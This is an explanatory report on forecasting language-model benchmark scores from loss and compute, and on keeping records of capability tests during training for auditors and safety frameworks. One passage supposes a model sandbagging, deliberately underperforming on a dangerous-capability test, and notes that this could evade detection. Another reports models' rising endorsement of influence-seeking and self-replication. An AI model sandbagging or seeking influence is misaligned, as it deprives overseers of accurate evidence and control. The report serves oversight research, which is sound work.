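Sudden jumps in task performance can sometimes be anticipated. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) tracked when models from four families reached fixed levels of accuracy on a set of simple tasks. The models learned the tasks in a similar order, with an average rank correlation of 0.81, and usually learned combined skills after their components. An auditor who saw the components appear would have some warning of the combined skill but would not know when it would arrive. Inspecting the model's internals might also help,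 because the mechanism behind an ability can develop gradually even when the ability appears suddenly, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes.

### How wrong options affect multiple-choice scores

Many benchmarks use multiple-choice questions, and the ten-token explanation doesn't apply when the answer is a single token. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues traced the calculation from loss to accuracy on 12 such benchmarks, using five model families, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024).

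The calculation starts with the model's loss on the right answer to one question. Taking the exponential of the negative loss gives the probability of that answer among everything the model could have written. The software then ignores everything except the listed options and works out the right answer's share of what remains:

$$s_{\text{right}} = \frac{p_{\text{right}}}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The sum covers all the options, including the right one. Finally, the software marks the question correct if the right option has the largest share. The following invented example has four options.

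| Step | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Loss on the right answer | 3.91 | 2.81 |
| Probability of the right answer | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| Probabilities of the wrong options | 0.010, 0.006, 0.004 | 0.075, 0.010, 0.005 |
| Right answer's share | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | Correct | Wrong |

The larger model assigns the right answer three times the probability that the smaller model does, but it still gets the question wrong because one tempting wrong option has gained even more probability. Even an accurate forecast of the right answer's loss would not have predicted this error.

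To see where predictability is lost, the researchers calculated how strongly each question's score correlated with training compute. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions when the score was the loss on the right answer. That share fell to about 40% when the score also included the wrong options, and fell further when the score was accuracy. Using the Brier score did not restore the high correlations, because it also depends on the wrong options. Switching to a smoother metric, as the 2023 paper proposed, is therefore not enough here.

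These fluctuations don't cancel out over many questions either. If probability moves from one wrong option to another, the mark may change on one question but not on another. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on each question. The researchers found that the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together, which might help. But for any given probability of the right answer, the probability on wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude. An auditor should at least ask for the logged probability of every option, since nobody can reconstruct it from the accuracy.

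### One average for many kinds of token

Averaging loss over a large body of text hides changes that matter for a particular task. Suppose one token in a thousand requires arithmetic, and a model's loss on those tokens falls from 3.0 to 0.5. The probability it typically assigns to the right token rises from 5% to 61%, but the average loss falls by only 0.0025. Repeat runs in Luo and colleagues' experiments differed by about 0.001 by chance, so an auditor would struggle to notice the change in a loss curve.

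In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) gave tokens different weights when averaging their loss. They measured the loss of more than 50 open models on every token in 550 examples based on six benchmarks. They then fitted the weights that best related these losses to the models' benchmark scores, and tested the result on larger models. The learned weights reduced the typical error on MMLU from about 15 percentage points with equal weights to about 4. The error on GSM8K fell from 27 points to 8, but equal weights did slightly better on HellaSwag. In a reasoning example, the heavily weighted tokens were those that required the model to combine information from earlier in the text.

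These results support the idea that a few tokens contain most of the information about a given skill. But the token weights come from benchmark scores, so an auditor can't simply replace ordinary loss with the weighted loss. A developer that chose the weights after seeing its own model's scores could make the weighted loss match those scores.

### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On some tasks, models with lower loss score worse, a pattern known as inverse scaling. Training optimizes a model to predict text as people wrote it, which isn't always what a task requires. If a user asks for a famous proverb with a different last word, a model that has memorized the proverb more thoroughly may be more likely to end it with the usual word.

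*Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, 2023) presents 11 datasets with this pattern from the Inverse Scaling Prize contest and suggests four causes. The proverb illustrates one, a preference for repeating memorized text over following instructions. Models may also imitate undesirable patterns in their training data, be misled by the examples in the prompt, or solve an easier task that resembles the real one.

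The last of these could explain why some declines reverse. A medium-sized model may have learned only the easier task, while a larger one can do the real task. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) tested larger models on the contest's tasks and found that six of the 11 scores fell and then rose as model size increased, as happened with GPT-4 on Hindsight Neglect. Adding one worked example to the prompt made all 11 trends either U-shaped or flat, so the decline was partly due to how the researchers had worded the prompt.

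Random seeds can create a similar pattern. In one of Zhao and colleagues' artificial tasks, average accuracy fell as models grew over some range of sizes, because fewer runs succeeded, even though the successful runs kept improving. An auditor who saw only the averages might wrongly conclude that larger models had lost the skill.

Inverse scaling also occurs on standard benchmarks, not only on tasks designed to produce it. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) found 115 benchmark questions on which larger models did worse. The share ranged from 3.9% of the science and maths questions tested from MMLU to 11.3% of the yes-or-no questions tested from BoolQ. Some questions probably qualified by chance, since the paper selected them by their scores. But a benchmark's average score can rise while performance on some of its questions falls.

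### What equal loss can confirm

All this might suggest that loss is nearly useless as evidence of capability. There is strong evidence against that, provided the pretraining data stays the same. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints while changing one feature of training at a time. They measured each model's loss on general text and its loss on the right answers to benchmark questions. The two followed this formula:

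$$L_{\text{task}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{task}}$$

The two *E* terms are irreducible losses, and *K* and κ are fitted constants. Model size, context length and optimizer settings hardly affected the curve. The tokenizer and the architecture made little difference, even between a transformer and Mamba, a very different design. Changing the pretraining data moved the curve a lot. The table shows models of about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens.

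| Pretraining text | Design | Average loss on general text | Average loss on right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| C4 (general web pages) | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| The Pile, without copyrighted text | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |
| | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |

The two Llama models trained on web pages have the same loss on general text, but the one trained on educational pages does far better on the benchmark answers. The models trained on The Pile have the lowest loss on general text but do worse on the answers than those trained on educational pages. The two designs get similar results when trained on the same dataset.

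Loss on the right answer is only the first step in calculating multiple-choice accuracy, so this study doesn't show that accuracy also matches. Other studies provide some evidence that it does. In Du and colleagues' experiments, models of different sizes had about the same accuracy at the same loss on all 12 tests. Lourie and colleagues, who call this pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence, found that accuracy on several easier tests followed the same trend for both model designs they compared.

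This correspondence lets an auditor check a claimed capability against an earlier model. Suppose a developer's earlier model reached a loss of 2.0 and scored 50% on a test. If a new model of a different size, trained on the same data, also reaches 2.0, it should score about 50% before any further training. A reported score of 30% would need an explanation. This check could be valuable when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous ability that an earlier model with the same loss had.

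The same curve is much less useful for predicting a new capability. If the new model's forecast loss is 1.8 and no earlier model went below 2.0, someone has to guess how the curve continues, even if the loss forecast is perfect. In Du and colleagues' study, the researchers could not have predicted the rise in MMLU scores from models with a loss above 2.2. Once a model's loss fell below that, they could use its scores to estimate those of any other model with the same loss and data.

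Developers rarely keep the data fixed from one generation to the next, and small changes can matter. Ge and colleagues trained two series of models on different proportions of the same sources, and at equal compute their scores on some tests differed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues saw a slight shift even when the only change was the removal of duplicates. When the data differs, which model looks better can also depend on the held-out text. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) used CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, to compare models trained on two web-based collections. Which collection gave the better score at a given loss depended on whether they measured loss on web text or code.

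A few changes to the model or the training method may also break the correspondence. Mayilvahanan and colleagues suspect weight tying, in which a model uses the same numbers to read tokens and to predict them. They also cite work in which adding layers gradually during training changed the relationship between perplexity and accuracy. Zhao and colleagues' experiments show that two otherwise identical runs can perform differently by chance near a threshold.

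An auditor can test whether the correspondence between loss and test scores holds for a particular developer, because a large run passes through the losses of the smaller runs. If the data is the same, the large run's checkpoints should score roughly the same on tests as the small models did at those losses. Du and colleagues found this agreement, with more scatter among unfinished runs. A large mismatch away from any loss threshold where scores jump would suggest that the data had changed, that test questions had leaked into one run's training data, or that some logged scores were wrong.

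## Methods for forecasting benchmark scores and how large their errors are

Forecasting the benchmark score of a model that will have a lower loss than any earlier one requires extrapolating a trend. Researchers have extrapolated from a developer's own small runs, from public scores of many developers' models, and from the early part of the new model's training run. The errors range from under one percentage point to more than ten and depend on the benchmark at least as much as on the method.

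### Two-step fits

Accuracy is harder to predict than loss because it also depends on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options, so many forecasters predict a loss first and then convert it into accuracy. Meta did this for Llama 3 in 2024. As Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, Meta related training compute to the loss on the right answers to one benchmark, ARC-Challenge, and then related that loss to accuracy. It used only models whose training compute was split optimally between model size and amount of training text.

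Bhagia's team wanted a method that also worked for models trained on much more text, and tried it on eight multiple-choice benchmarks. They trained a ladder of 16 models, with four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters and between 20 and 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The forecast for each benchmark took three steps:

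1. Measure each small model's loss on the right answers, in bits per byte, and fit Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to this task loss, $L_{\text{task}}$, instead of the loss on general text.

2. Take the loss and accuracy of about 1,400 checkpoints from the same runs, and fit an S-shaped curve that starts near chance and levels off as the loss falls:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{a}{1+e^{-k(L_{\text{task}}-L_0)}} + b$$

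3. Put the target's parameters *N* and tokens *D* into the first formula, and the resulting loss into the second.

The ladder took about 1% of the compute of the two targets combined. These were the results, in percent:

| Benchmark | 7B forecast | 7B actual | 13B forecast | 13B actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 83.0 |
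| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The forecasts were within about 2 points on the first four benchmarks and missed by an average of 6.9 points on the others. Most of the large errors were underestimates, which are worse for safety than overestimates. A developer that relied on one to show that a model would stay below a dangerous level could have been wrong by 10 points.

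Errors in the two steps can add up or cancel out. For the 7B model on ARC-Challenge, the predicted loss was 7.0% too high, and the second curve would have underestimated accuracy even with the true loss. Together, these errors made the forecast 16.9% lower than the actual score. On BoolQ, which the team left out of the main results because the small models did not improve steadily on it, the loss forecast was off by 11.4% but the final forecast by only 1.8%. Because a score forecast may be accurate only because two errors cancel out, an auditor should check each step separately.

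Forecast errors tended to be larger on benchmarks where the loss fluctuated more across the last ten checkpoints of the largest of the small models. An auditor can measure that fluctuation before the large run starts.

The choice of intermediate loss also had a large effect on the errors. When Bhagia and colleagues used the loss on general web text instead of the loss on right answers, the error for the 7B model on ARC-Challenge fell from 16.9% to 1.4% of the score, but the error for the 13B model on MMLU rose from 0.7% to 5.0%. A registered forecast should therefore name the intermediate loss.

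The forecast should also specify the test format. Bhagia's team compared the model's loss on the full text of each answer, because small models can't pick an answer by its letter. The same model may get a different MMLU score when it has to answer with a letter.

### Direct fits from compute to accuracy

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, skip the intermediate loss. They first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect score is 1, then fit two constants for each benchmark:

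$$Q = \frac{\text{accuracy}-\text{chance}}{1-\text{chance}}, \qquad -\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose a model scores 47.5% on a multiple-choice test with four options, so *Q* is 0.30 and −ln *Q* is 1.20. If α is 0.3, ten times the compute halves −ln *Q* to 0.60, which raises *Q* to 0.55 and accuracy to about 66%. OpenAI's HumanEval formula had the same shape but used the average of the logarithms of pass rates on individual problems. Krajewski's team takes the logarithm of the average score, so its formula predicts the figure that developers usually publish.

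The researchers fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and tested it on runs up to 6.7 times larger. The average error over 12 benchmarks was 2.0 points. The error was 0.7 points on ARC-Challenge and 5.6 on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. On LBPP, a coding test, the error was 1.5 points, which was 13% of the score because the models solved few of the problems.

Krajewski and colleagues also compared their formula with two-step fits on their own runs. The direct formula's average error was 2.0% of the score, against 6.4% to 6.7% for two-step fits. They attribute the larger errors to the second step, which amplifies errors from the first. The comparison probably excluded the maths and code tests, because 2.0% is close to the formula's average error on the six multiple-choice benchmarks and well below its 4.7% average on all 12.

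This doesn't settle which approach is better. Bhagia's team also tried a one-step formula, and it did worse than their two-step method on four of the eight benchmarks. But their formula had seven constants, which are harder to estimate than two. They also forecast much further ahead, to models that used about 80 and 200 times the compute of the largest ladder run, and an average error measured at 6.7 times the compute is little guide to the error at 200 times.

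The direct formula requires the small and large runs to have the same data mix, training recipe and ratio of tokens to parameters. A version with separate terms for *N* and *D* handled different ratios, with an average error of 1.8 points. The researchers left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, and found that fits could be fragile below a certain amount of compute, which varied by benchmark. When they trained models only on general web pages, scores on code and maths stayed at chance, so there was no trend to extrapolate. They tested only pretrained models of one standard design and did not calculate error intervals. The basic version of the formula, like OpenAI's HumanEval formula, assumes that enough compute would produce a perfect score.

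### When the small models score near zero

If small models can't do a task at all, a fit to their row of zeros is nearly useless. van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, get around this by giving the models part of the answer. They might show a model the first 30% of a worked solution, or the whole solution with 70% of its words hidden. They repeat the test with different amounts of help and fit one formula to all the scores:

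$$\text{Accuracy} = \max\left(F,\; \ell + \frac{u-\ell}{1+e^{-(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)}}\right)$$

Here *C* is the logarithm of compute, *H* is the amount of help, *F* is the floor at which weak models score, and ℓ and *u* are the lower and upper limits of the S-shaped curve. In this formula, extra help has the same effect as some amount of extra compute. The forecast for the large model is the formula's value with no help.

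The most detailed test used the Delphi models and GSM8K. It used a variant of the method in which a stronger model that had seen the solution influenced each token the small model chose. From models trained with at most 10²⁰ FLOP, the method forecast the score of a model trained with 10²³ FLOP to within 3 points of the actual 25.9%. A standard fit to the same models was 13 points too low. Across five model families and three benchmarks, hints of all kinds reduced the median error from 21 points to 4.3.

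The 21 points come from a weak competitor, a simple curve fitted to scores that were mostly near zero. In one case, it predicted almost 100% for a model that scored 12%. But an error of 4.3 points would be good for such a difficult forecast even without that comparison. The method needs worked solutions, and its accuracy is sensitive to random variation between runs. The average error on Delphi was 10.2 points with only the original run at most compute levels, compared with 3.3 when van Adrichem and colleagues averaged repeat runs with different random seeds. They have not yet tried the method on safety tests.

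### Fits across many developers' models

Outsiders rarely have data from a closed developer's small training runs, but they can use public benchmark scores. Ruan and colleagues (2024) used these to develop observational scaling laws. They put the scores of many models in a table and extracted the few underlying factors that best explained the differences between models. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) reports that the first factor explains about 80% of the variation and works as a measure of general capability. Within one family of models, a forecaster can relate compute to this measure, and the measure to a benchmark score, but only after someone has tested several models from that family.

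Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask how high a score developers can reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. They collected scores for thousands of open models, most of them trained further after pretraining. For each benchmark, they fitted an S-shaped curve meant to lie above 98% of the models, then checked whether 98% of the models released in the next period also fell below it.

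On four of six benchmarks, the share of models that stayed at or below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the 98% target. That is a loose margin, because a share of 96% would mean that twice as many models as intended had beaten the curve. The share also doesn't measure how far those models beat it. The test covered only forecasts about three months ahead, at amounts of compute within the range of the earlier models.

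The curve for hard maths problems kept moving. The estimated limit for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end, while the limit on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, rose from 15% to 52%. An auditor could use an up-to-date curve to spot a suspiciously low score. If a developer reports 20% where similar models reach 55%, the developer may not have tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. An auditor using an old curve could miss this on a task where training methods are improving quickly.

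Pimpale's team wanted to forecast the performance of the best agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. The team tested six methods on 38 models by using the older models to predict the newer ones' scores. The method they chose needs no compute figures. It extends the trend in the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where users choose between two models' answers, and then converts the predicted rating into a benchmark score. The typical error for the best models was 9.5 points, but the tests covered short periods, some of only two months.

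In early 2025, the team published these forecasts for January 2026:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Simple setup | Best setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity challenges | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench | AI research engineering (human experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

Anthropic reported 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If no other agent did better by January 2026, Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 87% was about 6 points too high. One possible reason is that their curve rises towards 100%, which is too high a limit if some tasks are faulty. They had warned that the forecast might be too low, because it did not account for models using more inference compute.

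The two columns also show how much a forecast depends on the setup. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified with the team's simple tools and 62.2% with the best public ones. A forecast that doesn't specify the tools and the number of attempts could be right under one setup and off by about 30 points under another.

### Forecasts from the early part of a run

Once the large run has started, a forecaster can use the run's early scores to predict its later ones. Hu and colleagues trained a small neural network to do this, using 144 public training runs with scores on 66 tasks. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a run, along with the probabilities that the model being trained assigned to 256,000 tokens of held-out text. It predicts the later scores and gives a range for each.

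The network's average error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.6 for S-shaped curves that convert loss into accuracy, even though the researchers gave those curves the true future loss. It is also one of the few methods here with tested error intervals, and its 80% intervals contained the actual score 77.6% of the time. About 90% of the improvement came from using a neural network and the early scores, and 10% from the token probabilities.

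The error is less impressive than it looks because the scores of these mostly small models don't vary much. On MMLU, the network's error was 2.0 points, compared with 3.9 for always guessing the average score of the training runs. The improvement was larger on HellaSwag, where the error fell from 6.6 points to 0.5. The researchers tested only classification tasks, so it is unclear whether the network could forecast scores on tasks such as writing code.

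*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (Patel, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how well an unfinished model predicts each token of an expert's solution, using statistics such as how often the expert's token is among the model's top guesses. These statistics change smoothly during training, and forecasts based on them had about half the error of existing methods when the final model used 18 times as much compute as the early checkpoints. The method may suit difficult tasks because the unfinished model doesn't have to solve any problems.

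As with loss, an auditor should compare the error of a forecast made during the run with the error of assuming that the latest score won't change.

### How many tasks improve predictably

All these methods assume that scores follow some regular trend. Lourie and colleagues tested this by re-examining the 46 tasks on which Gadre's team had evaluated its models. Performance improved smoothly along a straight line, after a simple transformation of the loss, on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, fluctuated heavily, showed no clear trend or rose suddenly.

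The 39% figure is not a general success rate for forecasts. The researchers counted S-shaped improvement as unpredictable because it is hard to extrapolate, but the two-step methods are designed to fit that shape. Many of the models were also small, and some tasks may become more predictable once models do better than chance. Still, a forecaster can't assume that scores on a new benchmark will be predictable.

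The choice of held-out text reversed the comparison between training corpora on CoQA and also affected the comparison on HellaSwag. There, models trained on two corpora followed the same trend when the researchers measured loss on web text, but one corpus looked much better when they measured loss on code.

The trends also depended on how the test was set up and which models were tested. CommonsenseQA scores changed direction in Gadre's experiments but improved steadily in another group's, which used a different number of answer options. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in the other group's results, but only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie's team excluded Social IQa because one version of the testing software listed wrong answers as correct. An auditor who finds an odd trend should therefore check the answer key before drawing conclusions about the model.

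The researchers acknowledge that their data came from two existing projects, which may share biases they missed. They also limit their conclusion to current practice and think better techniques might overcome the problems.

One response is to forecast an average over many tasks. Gadre and colleagues did this with a formula that relates loss to the average error rate:

$$\text{Error rate} = \epsilon - k e^{-\gamma L}$$

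For a model with 6.9 billion parameters, one set of forecasts of the average error rate on 17 tasks was off by 0.05% to 2.9% of its value, depending on the training corpus. Forecasts for HellaSwag alone were off by 26% to 82%. *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) forecasts the score on each of 17 tasks separately and combines them into an overall forecast of 38.4%. The model's actual overall score was 38.7%.

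Averages are easier to predict because errors in opposite directions cancel out. If forecasts for 17 tasks were each typically off by 7 points, and the errors were independent, the average would typically be off by only 1.7 points. Gadre's team also chose tasks on which at least one small model had scored at least 10 points above chance. A developer can apply that rule before the large run, but, like OpenAI's exclusion of the hardest HumanEval problems, it leaves out abilities that only large models have. Even the average was hard to forecast from very small models, with the error rising from 0.05% to 10.6% when the fit did not include a 1.4-billion-parameter model.

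An accurate forecast of the average score is good evidence that the developer understands how its models improve overall, but weak evidence about a particular dangerous ability, because a large error on one task would barely change the average.

### Records and errors compared

The errors below come from different benchmarks and different gaps in scale between the small and large models, so they can't be used to rank the methods. "Points" are percentage points of accuracy.

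| Method | Records required | Typical error | Could an auditor rerun it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step fit (Bhagia and colleagues) | Size, tokens, task loss and accuracy for every small run, including checkpoints | 0.3 to 2.1 points on four benchmarks, 3.1 to 11.1 on four others | Yes, from the logged scores |
| Direct fit (Krajewski and colleagues) | Compute and final accuracy of every small run | 2.0 points on average, up to 5.6 | Yes, and it needs the fewest records |
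| Average over tasks (Gadre and colleagues) | Loss and all task scores, including those of a medium-sized run | 0.05% to 2.9% of the average error rate | Yes, if the developer provides the individual scores |
| Hinted fit (van Adrichem and colleagues) | Small models' weights, repeat runs and worked solutions | 4.3 points (median) | Only with access to the models, since ordinary logs have no hinted scores |
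| Curve for the best open models (Zhang and colleagues) | Public scores and compute estimates | Share of models below the curve within 2 percentage points of target on four of six benchmarks | Yes, without the developer's help if its compute is public |
| Release date and user ratings (Pimpale and colleagues) | Public ratings, dates and scores | 9.5 points | Yes, without the developer's help |
| Neural network (Hu and colleagues) | Scores from the first 20% of the run and probabilities for individual tokens | 2.0 points | Yes, if the developer kept the token probabilities or the checkpoint |

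## What capability tests during training add to the record

Forecasts of benchmark scores can miss by ten points or more. Developers can check a forecast before training ends by running in-training evaluations, which are capability tests on the run's checkpoints. A series of these tests shows how an ability grew, although each score is noisy and usually underestimates the finished model's ability.

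### From checkpoint to logged score

The developer should set the testing schedule before the run starts, so that nobody can later skip a test whose results might look bad. At each scheduled point, the software saves a checkpoint, and the developer tests a copy of it while the run continues.

The developer has to adapt a pretraining checkpoint before testing it, because the checkpoint continues text instead of following instructions. If the prompt asks it to fix a bug, it may write a second bug report. The developer can put a few solved examples in the prompt or briefly fine-tune a copy of the checkpoint on instructions and answers. The developer can also train the copy a little further, separately from the main run, while lowering the learning rate. The copy then attempts the tasks, a program or a person marks the answers, and the developer logs the result.

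Even an adapted copy usually does worse than the finished model, which will have had more training and may have better tools. Better tools alone nearly doubled Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on SWE-bench Verified. A high score halfway through a run is therefore good evidence that the finished model will have the ability, but a low score is only weak evidence that it won't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* similarly treats the result of a single round of elicitation on a finished model as a lower bound on what the model can do.

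### What each entry should contain

A bare score is almost useless a year later. To repeat or reinterpret a test, an auditor needs the following.

| Entry | Use to an auditor |
|---|---|
| Checkpoint identifier, such as a code computed from the weights | Shows which weights the developer tested and which branch of the run they came from |
| Compute and tokens so far | Places the score on the forecast curve |
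| Test version and date | Accounts for corrected answer keys and replaced tasks |
| Prompts and any fine-tuning of the copy | Shows whether two scores in the series are comparable |
| Tools and time limits | Separates a better model from a better setup |
| Sampling budget (attempts and tokens allowed per task) | Accounts for gains from extra inference compute |
| Raw outputs and a mark for every question | Lets the auditor rescore the test and find refusals or cheating |

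The format of a test's prompts affects its results. In *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Held, Hall and colleagues (2025) tested models on MMLU's exam questions in three formats. For each format, they measured the share of variation in loss on the answers that training compute explained, and the best accuracy any model reached.

| Format | Variation explained by compute | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
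| The prompt lists the options, and the model answers with a letter | 28% | 82.0% |
| The prompt omits the options, and the software compares the probabilities of the full answers | 68% | 57.7% |
| The prompt lists the options, and the software compares the probabilities of each letter with its full answer | 61% | 81.3% |

A developer that switched from the second format to the first partway through a run could record a large jump without any change in the model. The third format seems best for a series because it is nearly as predictable as the second and nearly as accurate as the first.

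### What a series shows that a final test can't

Suppose a developer has promised stronger security if its model reaches 50% on a 200-question test of hacking skills. The developer forecasts that the model will score below 50% at the end of training, and also forecasts its scores during training. These numbers are invented.

| Share of training compute used | Forecast | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | 22% |
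| 50% | 31% | 38% |
| 75% | 38% | 51% |
| 100% | 43% | 33% |

The scores recorded during training suggest that the model reached the threshold between half and three-quarters of the way through, and that its score was rising by about 15 points per quarter of the run. Three-quarters of the way through, its score was 13 points above the forecast, and the developer could still have paused training or tightened security. An auditor who saw only the final score of 33% would probably be reassured, because it is well below both the threshold and the forecast.

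This check is possible only if the developer forecasts intermediate scores as well as the final one. Scores above the forecast should carry more weight than scores below it, because a model tends to do worse partway through training than at the end.

The fall from 51% to 33% could have several causes. Safety training may have taught the model to refuse questions about hacking, in which case the raw outputs will contain refusals, and a version without that training should score higher. The test setup may have changed. The model may also have recognised the test and deliberately done badly, which researchers call sandbagging. Comparing scores across a series of tests would not detect a model that sandbagged from the start, because there would be no earlier high score.

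### How much of a change could be chance

If a model answers a share *p* of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With 200 questions and a score near 50%, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the 95% range extends roughly 7 points either way. The 51% in the example is compatible with a true ability of 45% or 57%. Halving the error would take 800 questions. When each task takes hours, a set of 40 is more realistic, and its standard error is 7.9 points.

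The difference between two checkpoints' scores is even noisier. If each checkpoint takes a separate set of 200 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so a gap of less than 10 points could easily be chance. Giving both the same questions reduces the noise, because a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. If their marks differ on 20% of the questions, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points, and a gap of 6 or 7 points is unlikely to be chance. An auditor needs both checkpoints' marks on every question to calculate this smaller error.

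Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A model with a true ability of 45% has about a 9% chance of scoring 50% or more on 200 questions. Over ten tests with fresh questions each time, the chance that at least one score reaches 50% is about 60%, even if the model never improves. The developer should therefore define in advance what counts as crossing a threshold. If a test for a dangerous ability gives a first high score, the developer should probably retest at once with more questions, since a false alarm does much less harm than missing a real crossing.

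### Spacing tests by compute or by time

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, its 2023 framework for managing catastrophic risks, required tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which also counts gains from better algorithms. The compute rule applied even in the middle of a run. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, set a target of testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

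Spacing tests by a fixed multiple of compute makes sense because the change in loss between two tests depends more on the ratio of their compute than on the difference. But it leaves long gaps late in a run. If a run uses the same machines for 100 days and developers test the model each time compute quadruples, the last two tests fall on day 25 and day 100. A dangerous ability that the model gained on day 30 could go undetected for ten weeks.

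A schedule based on time closes that gap, and it also catches improvements that take little compute, such as better prompts and tools. But a developer that triples its computing capacity fits three times as much training between tests. Neither schedule suits RL well, because a short stretch of RL can add a lot of ability. A sensible plan would test at multiples of compute until the run matches the developer's previous best model, then every week or two, with an extra test at each change of training stage.

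The spacing between tests also limits how precisely a developer can date a change, because an ability can appear at any point between two tests. A developer that keeps the checkpoints from between scheduled tests can test them later to narrow down the date, which is a good reason not to delete them until the next result is in.

### Risk-related answers as compute grows

Held and colleagues also measured how answers related to AI risk change with scale. They trained 255 separate models instead of following one run. They trained 85 models on each of three text collections, using between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP per model. The questions came from 154 datasets that Anthropic created with the help of language models. For each group of questions, the researchers calculated the average probability that a model assigned to the answer matching a risky behaviour.

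With more compute, the models became more likely to endorse self-improvement, gaining influence and self-replication. Answers that matched scheming or incorrigibility (resisting correction by humans) mostly stayed about as likely or became less likely. The largest change in those two groups was a fall of 0.39 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute.

The study is weak evidence about frontier models. All the averages were within a few points of 50%, so the models were close to guessing. Even the largest model used only about 1/25,000 of the compute of Marin's 535-billion-parameter run. The study also measured raw pretrained models' responses about risky behaviour, which may differ from what a finished agent does.

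The method is more useful to an auditor than the results. To see whether one category improves faster than another, the researchers fitted the ratio of their errors:

$$G(C) = \frac{E_{\text{category}}(C)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(C)} = \gamma\, C^{\Delta\beta}$$

Here γ sets the initial gap, and Δβ is negative if the category improves faster than the baseline. On one text collection, loss on humanities questions was 1.29 times the loss on science and maths questions at 10¹⁸ FLOP and about 1.03 times at 10²⁰. An auditor could compare hacking questions with general ones in the same way to find out whether a dangerous ability is improving faster than the model overall.

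The study also suggests that checkpoints from a single training run may not follow the same trend as a series of increasingly large models. Held and colleagues compared the models' loss on varieties of English from different countries. The gaps between American English and other varieties changed as models got larger, but hardly changed as a 40-million-parameter model trained on more text. Only the amount of text grows during a single run, so a gap that closes between a small model and a large one might not close during the run.

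### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, contains the most detailed official expectations. Developers can voluntarily use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The chapter applies to models with "systemic risk", a category that the Act ties to training compute.

Developers that sign the Code must name and justify the trigger points at which they will run extra tests. They can define these points by time, training compute, development stage, user access, inference compute or the tools a model can use. The tests can be "lighter-touch", for example fully automated, and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. If the results are worrying, developers are supposed to test more broadly or deeply, or carry out a full risk assessment.

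This sensibly lets developers run lighter-touch tests often and more demanding ones rarely. But the Code sets no minimum frequency, so a developer could choose trigger points that are far apart if it can justify them to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these models. Lighter-touch tests also don't have to meet the elicitation standards, so their scores may be well below what the model can do.

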